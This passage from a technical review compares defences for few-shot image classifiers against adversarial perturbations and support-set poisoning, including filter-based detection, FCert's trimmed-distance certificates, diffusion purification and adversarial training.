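Whether the normal or the reversed rule is right depends on the attack, which the user doesn't know. Users have their classifier's weights, so they could attack it themselves to find out which rule to use, but for the Cross-Attention Network with noise, trying only PGD would mislead them. The AUROC against PGD is 0.657 on miniImageNet and 0.868 on CUB, which favours the normal rule, while the AUROC against the other attack is 0.007 and 0.024, which favours the reversed one.

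One way around this is to flag any set whose U is unusually high or unusually low for a clean set. On the same bell-curve assumption, with 2.5% false alarms at each end, this rule would catch about 94% of corrupted sets at an AUROC of 0.007. It would catch fewer than the normal rule where that rule already works, about 60% compared with 72% at an AUROC of 0.942. Tan and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it can't help if a filter's scores for clean and corrupted sets largely overlap.

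In 2020, Tan and colleagues chose not to reverse the rule for noise. They argued that reversing it would be inconsistent, and took the low scores as a clear sign that noise is unreliable. A year later, they reversed the rule for bit reduction because this improved detection, and applied the reversed rule to all three classifiers in the chart comparing the filters.

It is unclear how that chart relates to the bit-reduction scores in the table above. According to the accompanying text, bit reduction does reasonably well in the chart for the Cross-Attention Network but not for the other two classifiers. The scores in the table fit that description as they stand: they are at least 0.938 for the Cross-Attention Network and at most 0.518 for the others. If the table followed the normal rule and the chart the reversed one, the chart would show 0.062 or less for the Cross-Attention Network and up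 to 0.943 for the Prototypical Network. So the scores in the table may already be reversed.

The label-based scores are evidence against this. For bit reduction on the Cross-Attention Network, U′ is at most 0.013. If someone had also reversed those values, then under the normal rule the filter would have changed labels in nearly every corrupted set while changing the scores less than in clean sets, which is hard to believe. The paper doesn't state which rule the tabulated values follow. Under either reading, no single rule works for all three classifiers, because any rule that raises the Prototypical Network's 0.057 to a useful level would drastically lower the Cross-Attention Network's 0.999.

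This narrows the claim that the method is independent of the attack. Tan and colleagues dropped the plain autoencoder after seeing that it detected attacks poorly, so attack results did guide the choice of filter, even though the formula for U contains nothing about the attack and the autoencoder trains without adversarial images. There is decent evidence for the feature-preserving autoencoder and median smoothing, since one rule worked for them in all 12 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack. The other three filters give much less support to the broader claim that self-similarity can be paired with filters in general. Both attacks were also made without regard to the filter, and attackers who know a filter have broken similar ones before.

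### Two general outlier detectors

ODIN and the isolation forest, which Tan and colleagues ran for comparison, did well in some settings and failed in others, so neither is a substitute for the split and the filter. ODIN looks for a low top probability, and it divides the classifier's scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(h_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(h_j/T)}$$

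With T = 1, scores of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of over 99.9%. With T = 100, the value that Tan and colleagues used, the same scores give it about 22%, just above an even split of 20%. The higher T keeps the probabilities from saturating near 1, so differences between confident predictions remain visible.

An isolation forest gives a sample the score

$$s = 2^{-\bar{\ell}/c(M)}$$

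where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average number of random cuts needed to separate the sample from the rest, and c(M) is a typical number of cuts for M data points. If c(M) is 10, a sample that takes 4 cuts scores 0.76 and one that takes 15 scores 0.35. Scores near 1 count as abnormal.

The forest learned from the training classes, so a new species might look abnormal simply because it is new. Tuning the forest on attacked data led to 4 trees for the Cross-Attention Network and 1,000 for RelationNet, and a user without attack samples could hardly have guessed either number.

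### Purification with generative models

Research on removing adversarial changes from images has moved on to generative models since 2021. The best-known method is DiffPure, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. DiffPure first adds some noise to the suspect image,

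$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where ε is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step *t* grows, and then lets the model remove it again. The noise drowns the attacker's pattern, and the model fills in what a natural picture would probably contain. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much turns the heron into some other bird. According to Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, such purifiers typically run only 10% or 15% of the full noising process.

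Chen and Lu say a purifier should also preserve the classifier's decision on clean images unlike those the purifier was trained on. They argue that diffusion models do this badly because they pull an unfamiliar image towards the nearest pictures in their training data. This is particularly relevant to few-shot learning, where the classes are new by definition. A diffusion filter might well make a rare heron look more like a common one, which would raise U for clean sets.

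Their measurements on ImageNet show roughly how much these models change a picture. DiffPure's output had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 13.5 steps out of 255 per colour value. That is more than the maximum change of 12 steps allowed to Tan's attacker. Chen and Lu's purifier, an autoencoder trained to turn adversarial images back into the clean originals, reached 34.8 decibels, or about 4.6 steps. However, it needs adversarial images for training, which Tan and colleagues deliberately avoided. Pixel errors are only a rough guide here, since the detector depends on the features.

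Diffusion has already entered few-shot classification as part of a defence with guarantees. In one version of their classifier, Lai and colleagues add strong noise to each image, average the CLIP features over 1,000 noisy copies, and optionally clean each copy with a diffusion model first. These are the accuracies without any attack, on 5-way 10-shot tasks:

| Dataset | No noise | Noise only | Noise and diffusion model |
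|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered-ImageNet | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| CUB | 96% | 80% | 90% |
| CIFAR-FS | 98% | 76% | 68% |

The diffusion model repaired most of the damage on Tiered-ImageNet and CUB but made it worse on CIFAR-FS. For the first two, Lai and colleagues used a ready-made model trained on ImageNet, which is also the source of Tiered-ImageNet's pictures. For CIFAR-FS, they had to train a diffusion model themselves. Each figure is based on only 50 queries, so a single picture changes it by two percentage points.

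On Tiered-ImageNet, the computation took 3,678 seconds with the diffusion model, about 670 times as long as the 5.5 seconds for the basic classifier without noise. Most of the difference comes from the 1,000 copies per image that the guarantee requires. A detector would need only one cleaned copy of each support sample.

Making a single purified copy of each image takes little time. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), a study of attacks on image collections that AI models search for information, purified 335,135 images with a diffusion method in about 23 hours on four A100 graphics processors. That is roughly one second per image on one processor, or under half a minute for the reserve's 25 photographs. The damage to clean images is a bigger concern, since accuracy without any attack fell from 0.82 to 0.70. Purification also did little against images that the attacker had paired with the wrong text,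 because a filter doesn't change what an image shows.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes a generative filter that rebuilds an image from a codebook of 512 learned entries, so it can reproduce little of an attacker's fine pattern. It needs one or a few passes and is more than 50 times faster than methods that refine an image over hundreds of steps. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success of two poisoning attacks to zero and kept clean accuracy above 91%. However, the codebook alone gave blurry images and lower accuracy. The tests also used an ordinary classifier with 1% of its training data poisoned, which is very different from a support set of five heron images that are all corrupted.

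*ECLIPSE* (2024) argues that earlier diffusion defences are unrealistic because they assume access to a whole clean training set. This objection is weaker in few-shot learning, where a purifier can train on the same large collection as the feature extractor, although it then won't have been trained on the classes it has to preserve.

A diffusion model can also repair the features instead of the pixels. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-guided Diffusion for Noise Few-Shot Learning*, start from the observation that the clean CLIP features of a class lie close to a space of few dimensions. They measure how far each support's feature vector $f_i$ lies outside that space,

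$$e_i = \lVert f_i - U_k U_k^\top f_i\rVert_2^2$$

where the columns of $U_k$ span the space, and they also measure how well the vector matches the class name. A support that fails both tests goes through a diffusion process that steers it back towards the space. The prototype is then a weighted average that includes the class name and gives less weight to supports that still fit badly.

This method can deal with a lorry among the support images for herons, which an image filter can't. On miniImageNet, accuracy was 80.0% with 40% of the labels swapped and 90.6% with none swapped. In a second experiment, which replaced supports with outliers, the reported accuracy at 0% noise was 87.9%. The two experiments should agree when there is no noise, so the figures call for some caution. Wu and colleagues report no results for adversarial perturbations, and the method looks poorly suited to an attack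 on a whole class. It repairs a sample only if the sample fails both tests, and the first test would probably pass five herons that have all moved the same way, because they still lie close to a space of few dimensions.

No one has tried these newer methods as the filter in Tan and colleagues' detector, so it is unknown whether they would beat median smoothing there. They are also not simple in the way smoothing is. A ready-made diffusion model is easy to download and run on 25 photographs, but it adds another large network. The user has to check how that network behaves on new classes, and an attacker can download it too.

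## Outvoting corrupted examples with trimmed distances

In the earlier line example, a single support sample at −40 changed the label of a query at 3 because it pulled its class's whole prototype with it. FCert, the classifier that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't use prototypes. It measures the distance from the query to each of the K support samples of a class, drops the K′ smallest and the K′ largest distances, and averages the rest. This average is the robust distance of the class:

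$$R^c = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c$$

Here $d_1^c \le d_2^c \le \dots \le d_K^c$ are the distances for class *c* in ascending order. FCert assigns the query to the class with the smallest robust distance. The user chooses K′, which can be at most (K − 1)/2, rounded down, so that at least one distance remains. With five supports and K′ = 2, FCert picks the class with the smallest median distance.

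On the line, class A has five supports at 0 and class B has five at 10, so the query at 3 is 3 away from each of A's supports and 7 away from each of B's. An attacker then moves some of A's supports to −40, which is 43 away from the query. A's robust distance becomes:

| A's supports at −40 | No trimming | K′ = 1 | K′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 19 | 16.3 | 3 |
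| 3 | 27 | 29.7 | 43 |

The classifier labels the query correctly as long as A's value stays below B's value of 7. It tolerates one outlier but not two with K′ = 1, and two but not three with K′ = 2.

FCert also drops the smallest distances because an attacker can pull a wrong class towards the query, as in a feature collision. If two of B's supports land exactly on the query, B's distances are 0, 0, 7, 7 and 7. Their plain average is 4.2, not far above A's 3, but the robust distance with K′ = 2 is still 7.

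Trimming can also remove useful evidence. Suppose three of the reserve's heron photographs show adults and two show juveniles, and the query is a juvenile. Its distance is 2 to each juvenile, 8 to each adult and 6 to every egret. The plain average for herons is 5.6, which gives the right label, but FCert with K′ = 2 uses the median, 8, and labels the query an egret. Wang and colleagues found no noticeable loss of accuracy on clean data as K′ increased, so such cases were probably rare in their datasets.

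### The worst an attacker can do

This rule is simple enough that Wang and colleagues can calculate exactly how much an attacker can change its result. Suppose a query's distances to A's supports are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its distances to B's are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. With K′ = 1, the robust distances are 3 and 8, and FCert predicts A. The attacker may now replace one sample in each class with anything.

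To raise A's average as much as possible, the attacker moves the sample at distance 1 beyond 5. FCert drops the 2 and the new large value, then averages 3, 4 and 5, which gives 4. Moving the sample further has no effect, because FCert drops it anyway. Moving a different sample can't do more harm, because the 1 would stay in the list. To lower B's average, the attacker moves the sample at distance 10 closer than 6. FCert then averages 6, 7 and 8, which gives 7. A's highest possible average, 4, is still below B's lowest, 7, so no attack on one sample per class can change the prediction.

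In general, corrupting T samples shifts the group of distances that FCert averages up by T places for the predicted class $\hat y$, and down by T places for a rival class *c*:

$$\overline R^{\hat y}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i^{\hat y} \qquad\qquad \underline R^{c}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i^{c}$$

These formulas hold for T up to K′. For larger T, at least one corrupted distance can stay in the average and make it arbitrarily large. If the upper bound for the predicted class is below the lower bound for every rival, the prediction cannot change. The largest T for which this is true is the certified poisoning size of that query.

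With K′ = 2 and T = 2, the bound for A is its largest distance, 5, and the bound for B is its smallest, 6, so the guarantee holds for two corrupted samples in each class. This condition is demanding because the query has to be closer to every support of its own class than to any support of another class. It always holds for every query if the class centres are more than four radii apart, the same separation that made a 1-shot classifier safe with any choice of supports. A guarantee against many corrupted samples therefore requires good features as well as trimming.

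The calculation is short because changing one support sample changes only one distance. In methods like MAML, which train the network on the support set, one sample can affect every weight. For such methods, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds the set of weights that training could reach when an attacker changes a limited number of samples.

### One limit per class or one for the whole set

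The example allowed the attacker to corrupt T samples in each class, which Wang and colleagues call an individual attack. In their group attack, T is the total for the whole support set. The attacker then does best to split T between the correct class and one rival, since corrupting a third class would not help. The user doesn't know the split in advance, so FCert checks every possible split against every rival. With T = 3, there are four possible splits, and a 5-way task has four rivals, which makes 16 comparisons.

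The difference matters when classes lie closer together. Suppose A's distances are again 1 to 5, but B's are now 4 to 8, and K′ = 2. If the attacker can corrupt two samples in each class, A's bound is 5 and B's is 4, so the guarantee fails. The certified poisoning size is 1. If the attacker has only two samples in total, there are three cases:

| Corrupted in A | Corrupted in B | Upper bound for A | Lower bound for B |
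|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A's bound is lower in all three, so the certified poisoning size for the group attack is 2.

Wang and colleagues also prove that their bounds are tight, meaning that one more corrupted sample (or one more per class) is enough for some attack to change the label or force a tie. In this example, an individual attacker with two samples per class can change the label using unaltered photographs. Replacing A's supports at distances 3 and 4 with copies of the one at 5 gives distances of 1, 2, 5, 5 and 5, with a median of 5. Replacing B's supports at 6 and 7 with copies of the one at 4 gives a median of 4, so the query goes to B. A person would notice exact copies, but several frames from the same burst of pictures would work nearly as well. No analysis could certify two corrupted samples per class here without further assumptions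 about what the attacker can do.

The certificates assume a clean support set, which a user cannot be sure of having, but the argument also works in reverse. If at most T of the reserve's photographs are corrupted, the clean set differs from the reserve's set only in those photographs. So if the certified poisoning size computed from the reserve's set is at least T, the clean set would have given the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the classifier also makes mistakes with clean photographs.

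The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified poisoning size is at least T. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size T.

### Comparison with voting and with unprotected classifiers

Earlier defences with guarantees rely on voting. Deep partition aggregation (DPA) splits the support set into separate parts with a hash function, builds a classifier from each part and takes a majority vote. Bagging does the same with many random samples of the support set. In a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, the *k* supports closest to the query vote for their classes. In each case, a few corrupted supports can change only some of the votes.

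Wang and colleagues compared FCert with these three methods, with Prototypical Networks and with a linear probe. They used frozen CLIP and DINOv2 features on CUB, CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet (a larger dataset similar to miniImageNet), with five, ten or fifteen classes and the same number of supports per class. They set K′ as large as possible.

The unprotected classifiers have no certificates, so Wang and colleagues attacked them and measured their remaining accuracy. In the individual attack, they used feature collisions with no limit on pixel changes, which is about as effective as putting a copy of the query into the wrong classes. They also moved T supports of the correct class far from the query when attacking prototypes, or replaced them with images of another class when attacking the linear probe.

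According to Wang and colleagues, FCert was about as accurate as the unprotected classifiers when there was no attack, and more accurate than every other method under attack. They show these comparisons in charts without printing the values. FCert's certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy that prototypes and linear probes kept under a single known attack. This is a strong result because certified accuracy is guaranteed against every possible attack of that size, while a better attack could lower the other methods' accuracy.

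FCert's advantage over voting comes partly from how the individual attack is defined. In a 5-way 5-shot task with one corrupted sample per class, five of the 25 images are corrupted. DPA split the images into five parts in this setting, and each part may contain a corrupted image, so every vote may be corrupted. In a vote among the five nearest neighbours, the attacker can place one corrupted sample from each of the four wrong classes, leaving every class with one vote. FCert trims the distances in each class separately, and four of the five distances in each class are still clean.

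DPA and bagging were also at a disadvantage because each of their small classifiers received one image per class only on average. If the division is effectively random, a given part has no images of a given class with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and its classifier then cannot vote for that class. Giving every part one image of each class would probably have made both methods more competitive.

Wang and colleagues drew 20 batches with one test image per class, which makes only 100 test inputs in the 5-way tasks. A single image changes accuracy by one percentage point, and an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 3 points. The true uncertainty may be larger because the five test images in a batch share a support set.

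Printed figures are available for one experiment on CUB, which used 15 classes, 15 supports per class, a K′ of only 5 and an individual attack. FCert's measured accuracy was 98.0% without corruption, 97.4% with two corrupted samples per class, 94.0% with four, 53.6% with six and zero with eight. Six is one more than K′, so one corrupted distance per class can enter the average, and accuracy drops sharply. With eight, most of the supports in each class are corrupted.

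The same experiment tested a version that weights the remaining distances by how similar each support is to the query. It did about equally well with up to four corrupted samples but fell to 40.7% with six, probably because a support the attacker has placed on the query looks more similar to it than any uncorrupted photograph, so it gets the most weight in the wrong class.

FCert takes very little time to run. With CLIP features, it took 7.6 milliseconds per test input to process the support set and 0.36 to classify, compared with 8.7 and 0.34 for prototypes. Bagging took 284 and 14 milliseconds.

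FCert needs only feature vectors, so it also works with models whose weights the user can't see. Wang and colleagues applied it to 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 text posts on 20 topics, using feature vectors from Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's APIs. Their charts show the same ranking as for images. The guarantee assumes a trustworthy feature provider and doesn't cover attacks that alter the query.

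The reviewers who accepted the paper questioned how common or realistic support poisoning is. This objection matters less because FCert takes little computation to run, so a user gives up little by adding it against a threat that may never appear.

### Adding the class names

A 2025 successor by Lai and colleagues, called LeFCert, adds something that an attacker who controls only photographs cannot change, the text of the class name. Its score for a class is

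$$R^c = \sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i^c + \lambda\,\bar q_c\, d(f, t_c)$$

where *f* is the query's feature vector, $t_c$ is the vector of the class name, λ sets the weight of the text, and $\bar q_c$ is the average distance from the class's photographs to its name. Lai and colleagues trim this average too, because an attacker could otherwise use it to change the weight. With λ = 0, the classifier makes the same predictions as FCert.

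They intend the name to count for more when the photographs lie close to it. Their formula does the opposite, because $\bar q_c$ grows as the photographs move away from the name. The classifier works well regardless. These are certified accuracies for 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP, where T is the total for the whole support set:

| Dataset | Method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
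| CIFAR-FS | Nearest neighbours | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | DPA | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% |
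| CUB | Nearest neighbours | 86% | 78% | 46% | 0% |
| CUB | DPA | 94% | 92% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% |

FCert's lead over DPA is much less clear here than in the original paper. DPA is ahead at T = 1 on CIFAR-FS and CUB, and the two are level at T = 3 on CUB. Each figure comes from only 50 test inputs, so leads of two or four points mean little. A close result is plausible when T counts corrupted samples across the whole support set. With ten supports per class, FCert can trim four distances at each end, and a vote among ten parts or ten neighbours still has a majority of six after four votes are corrupted. All these methods lose their guarantee at T = 5.

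LeFCert's large lead comes from the text, and λ = 25 gives the text a lot of influence. If the photographs' average distance to the name is 0.75, for example, a change in the query's distance to the name counts about nine times as much as an equal change in its average distance to the photographs. A classifier that used only the names would keep its full accuracy for any T because it would ignore the support set. Bensaid and colleagues found with PE-Core that names alone can work well, but Lai and colleagues don't include a names-only classifier in this comparison, so the table doesn't show how much the photographs add to LeFCert.

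Another of their ideas would help any such classifier. A certificate for one query must hold even if the attacker designs the whole attack around that query, but the same poisoned support set is used for every query. Suppose two corrupted photographs can change one query's label only if both are herons, and another query's label only if both are egrets. Neither query has a certificate for T = 2, but no single attack can change both labels, so at least one prediction is safe.

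Lai and colleagues search every way of dividing T among the classes for the one that puts the most queries at risk. In a single Tiered-ImageNet task with T = 4, this raised the share of correct predictions they could guarantee from 71% to 85%. FCert, with separate certificates, guaranteed 49%.

### Median and weighted prototypes for mislabelled photographs

Similar methods also appear in research on honest labelling mistakes. Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, keep the prototype but replace the mean with something less sensitive to outliers. Their simplest choice is the spatial median, the point *p* with the smallest total distance to the class's feature vectors $h_i$:

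$$p = \arg\min_p \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert p-h_i\rVert_2$$

The geometric median has no direct formula, so a computer finds it iteratively. Each sample pulls on the median with the same strength, however far away it is. If three correct supports are at −1, 0 and 1 on a line and two wrong ones are at 10, the mean is 4 and the median is 1. Moving the wrong ones to 1,000 would raise the mean to 400 and leave the median at 1.

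Liang and colleagues also tried weighted averages. They give each support a score $a_i$ for its average similarity to the other supports of its class, and convert the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(a_i/\tau_w)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/\tau_w)}$$

A smaller constant $\tau_w$ concentrates the weight more on the most typical samples. In one of their versions, $a_i$ is minus the average squared distance and $\tau_w$ is 25. With four supports at 0 and one at 10, each support at 0 then scores −25 and the outlier scores −100. The outlier gets a weight of about 1%, so the prototype lies at 0.12, compared with 2 for the mean.

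Liang and colleagues tested these prototypes on 10,000 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet with a four-layer feature extractor. They either drew the wrong images from the task's other classes at random or took them all from one wrong class:

| Prototype | All correct | 1 of 5 wrong | 2 of 5 wrong | 3 of 5 wrong | 2 of 5 wrong, same wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.3% | 62.4% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 47.8% |
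| Spatial median | 68.5% | 63.2% | 51.9% | 39.3% | 48.8% |
| Weighted by cosine similarity | 68.2% | 63.5% | 52.4% | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Learned by a transformer | 68.5% | 65.1% | 56.7% | 42.6% | 54.0% |
| Mean without the wrong images | 68.2% | 66.1% | 62.6% | 56.9% | 62.6% |

The median and the similarity weights lose almost no accuracy on clean sets, but they gain at most 2 points over the mean. Leaving out the wrong images gains 11 points when two of five are wrong. The simple methods probably help so little because a mislabelled photograph is not an extreme outlier like the one at −40. In the features of a small network, an egret mislabelled as a heron may lie about as close to the herons as they lie to one another, so the mistake can't be detected from its position.

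The transformer, a network that compares all the support samples with one another, closes more of the gap. It needs separate training on deliberately mislabelled support sets, so it is not a simple method.

Wrong images do more damage when they all come from the same class, because they pull the prototype in the same direction. Two images from outside the task lowered the accuracy of the mean to 57.1%, while two from the same rival class lowered it to 47.8%. An attacker would choose the most harmful arrangement, so results for random mistakes probably underestimate the damage from support poisoning. Liang and colleagues state that their similarity weights assume the correct samples outnumber those of any single wrong class.

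Median and weighted prototypes remain in use. *MARGIN* (2026), a method for finding vulnerabilities in code, uses the spatial median of each class's feature vectors as its prototype. *Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (2025) weights support images and gives no weight to those below a threshold. These methods may well resist some attacks, but they lack FCert's certificate. Wang and colleagues name other robust averages as a possible extension of their analysis.

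### When the corrupted photographs are the majority

Trimming works only if most samples in each class are clean. FCert needs at least 2T + 1 support samples in a class to withstand T corrupted ones, so it can't protect 1-shot or 2-shot tasks. If three of five support samples are corrupted, the middle distance can come from a corrupted one. In the line example with three outliers, trimming removes the two clean samples' distances of 3 and leaves a distance of 43.

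Class names can compensate for some of this. Deng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *CRoF*, trained classifiers on CLIP features with ten photographs per class and replaced a growing share of the labels in each class with a single wrong one. CRoF adds more detailed class descriptions, and it spreads each photograph's label over the three classes that CLIP finds most similar, with extra weight on the given label. If the given label isn't among the three, CRoF ignores it. Tip-Adapter-F, the basic method in this comparison, stores the support features and tunes them. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the accuracies were:

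| Wrong labels per class | Tip-Adapter-F | With CRoF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| 20% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| 40% | 79.8% | 88.9% |
| 60% | 58.3% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 26.5% | 78.0% |

CRoF recovers most of the loss, but CLIP reached 85.9% on this dataset from class names alone. With 60% of the labels wrong, the photographs no longer helped, and with 80% wrong, they made accuracy worse than using class names alone. These experiments changed only labels, so they don't show how CRoF would handle altered pixels.

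One kind of guarantee can hold even when more than half of a class's photographs are corrupted, but only if the change to each photograph is limited. In the version of LeFCert that uses noise and a diffusion model, a small change to the pixels can move the averaged features only a short way. On Tiered-ImageNet, Lai and colleagues certified 48% of test inputs against seven corrupted photographs, even if all seven were among the ten of one class.

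The permitted change is tiny, however. The square root of the summed squared pixel changes may be at most 0.1. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, spreading this evenly over a 224 × 224 image changes each value by about 0.07 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The attacker in Tan and colleagues' experiments could change each value by 12 steps, about 180 times as much.

That attacker corrupts all five photographs of a class, so trimming has no effect. If all of A's supports move to −20, each is 23 away from the query, and the robust distance is 23 for every K′. B is only 7 away, so the classifier picks B. Tan and colleagues built their detector for this case. The detector can miss a single corrupted photograph, but FCert with K′ = 2 can drop that photograph's distance without identifying it as corrupted.

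## Training a more robust feature extractor

Neither the filter nor the trimmed average changes the feature extractor, which turns barely visible changes in pixels into large changes in features. If the extractor magnified such changes less, even an attacker who controlled all five heron photographs could not move them far in feature space.

The usual way to train such a network is adversarial training:

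$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each training image *x*, PGD looks for the change δ that raises the error most, and training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the altered image. Training this way takes far more data than a support set contains, so a few-shot classifier has to learn robustness beforehand, on other classes.

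### Adversarial querying

Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, began by attacking ordinary few-shot classifiers. A query attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of Prototypical Networks, R2D2 and MetaOptNet to zero. Their remedy, adversarial querying, adds an attack to the practice tasks used in training:

1. Draw a practice task with a support set and some queries.
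2. Build the classifier from the clean support set.
3. Alter each query, within the budget, to raise the classifier's error on it.
4. Adjust the extractor's weights to reduce the error on the altered queries. The gradient passes back through step 2, so the extractor also learns to produce good classifiers from clean supports.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{S,(q,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(S,\,q+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

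After training, the user builds a classifier from the support set in the normal way, with no extra computation. These are the results for 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet, with training times for 60 epochs (passes of training) on four graphics processors:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial querying | Accuracy on attacked queries, adversarial querying | Training time, ordinary and adversarial |
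|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Network | 70.2% | 52.0% | 28.0% | 2.8 and 3.9 hours |
| R2D2 | 73.0% | 57.9% | 31.5% | 4.0 and 10.9 hours |
| MetaOptNet | 78.1% | 60.7% | 28.1% | 19.5 and 92.6 hours |

The loss of 15 to 18 points in clean accuracy is large. Out of 1,000 camera pictures, the reserve would misclassify 150 to 180 more, even if nobody attacked the classifier.

### Why the training leaves the supports clean

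Goldblum and colleagues perturb only the queries because they want correct labels for attacked queries, and the error on altered queries measures exactly that. Perturbing the supports as well would double the number of attacks to compute. Perturbing only the supports would train the classifier to label clean queries correctly after learning from altered supports, which they reject as the wrong goal. For a defence against support poisoning it is nearly the right one:

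$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{S,(q,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(S+\delta,\,q),\,y\big)\Big]$$

They didn't train a model this way, but they did train a version of MAML with both queries and supports perturbed. On 5-shot miniImageNet, it did slightly worse than the version trained with only queries perturbed. Accuracy was 22.6% instead of 23.1% on attacked queries, and 30.0% instead of 33.5% on clean ones. On Omniglot, accuracy on attacked queries fell from 95.9% to 77.7%, but recovered to 95.7% when MAML also learned each new task from perturbed supports.

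Of these experiments, those last runs come closest to testing altered supports. When MAML adapted to a new task, PGD changed the support images to raise the network's error on them. MAML then learned from the altered images with their correct labels. Goldblum and colleagues meant this as a defence, but it resembles the swap attack, which also puts correctly labelled adversarial images into the support set. The accuracies on clean queries therefore give some idea of how much altered supports harm each model. ADML is an earlier robust variant of MAML.

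| Training of MAML | Clean supports | Perturbed supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.3% | 32.5% |
| ADML | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Adversarial querying | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| Adversarial querying, adapting only the last layer | 40.1% | 39.9% |
| Queries and supports perturbed | 30.0% | 30.4% |

Perturbed supports lower the ordinary model's accuracy by 28 points but barely affect the robust models. Even so, the standard version with adversarial querying is no more accurate on perturbed supports than the ordinary model, because its training had already lowered its accuracy by about as much. ADML and the version that adapts only its last layer do better.

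The test is also mild, because PGD raised the error on the support images themselves, whereas an attacker would try to raise it on later queries. Xu and colleagues' MetaAttacker did more damage to MAML while altering only 10 of the 25 support images.

### The assumption of a clean support set

Much of the research on robust few-shot learning assumes that the attacker cannot poison the support set. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, state that the attacker can manipulate the queries but has no access to the support set. Their method trains on altered queries in practice tasks, with separate penalties for differences in features and in predictions between the clean and altered copies of a query.

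On 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, their method raised accuracy under a PGD query attack from 0.8% to 32.4% and reduced clean accuracy only from 70.9% to 67.7%. That loss is much smaller than in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, but the attacks were also much weaker. They could change each pixel value by at most 0.01 of the colour range, or about 2.6 steps out of 255, compared with 8 steps for Goldblum and colleagues.

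Later work still assumes that the supports are clean, though not always explicitly. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation*, train two copies of an extractor, one on practice tasks and the other to tell all the training classes apart. A third network keeps a running average of their weights. In the loss for the practice tasks, the prototypes come from unaltered supports and only the query is perturbed.

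With the same 12-layer network on 5-shot miniImageNet, the method reached 68.8% clean accuracy, compared with 64.5% for adversarial querying. Under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of query attacks, it reached 50.5%, compared with 25.7%. Training took 16.9 hours. Replacing PGD with a one-step attack cut this to 5.3 hours and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The main tables don't include an ordinarily trained network, so it is unclear how much clean accuracy the method still loses.

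There is less evidence from 2025. *ANROT-HELANet* (2025) generates adversarial samples for training, as Goldblum and Dong do, and adds an attention-based loss. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) works on a related task, finding images that differ from a few normal examples. It trains a small network on four noisy copies and one attacked copy of each support image. The original support images appear to serve as the clean reference. If so, a poisoned support would give the network the wrong training target. Lai and colleagues (2025) do defend against poisoned supports, but they change the classification rule rather than train a robust extractor.

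### A simpler way to train the extractor

Adversarial querying attacks a newly built classifier in every practice task. In *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022) drop the practice tasks and run standard adversarial training on all the training classes at once. They use seven PGD steps with a budget of 8/255 and keep a running average of the extractor's weights. They then freeze the extractor and build each new classifier from clean supports.

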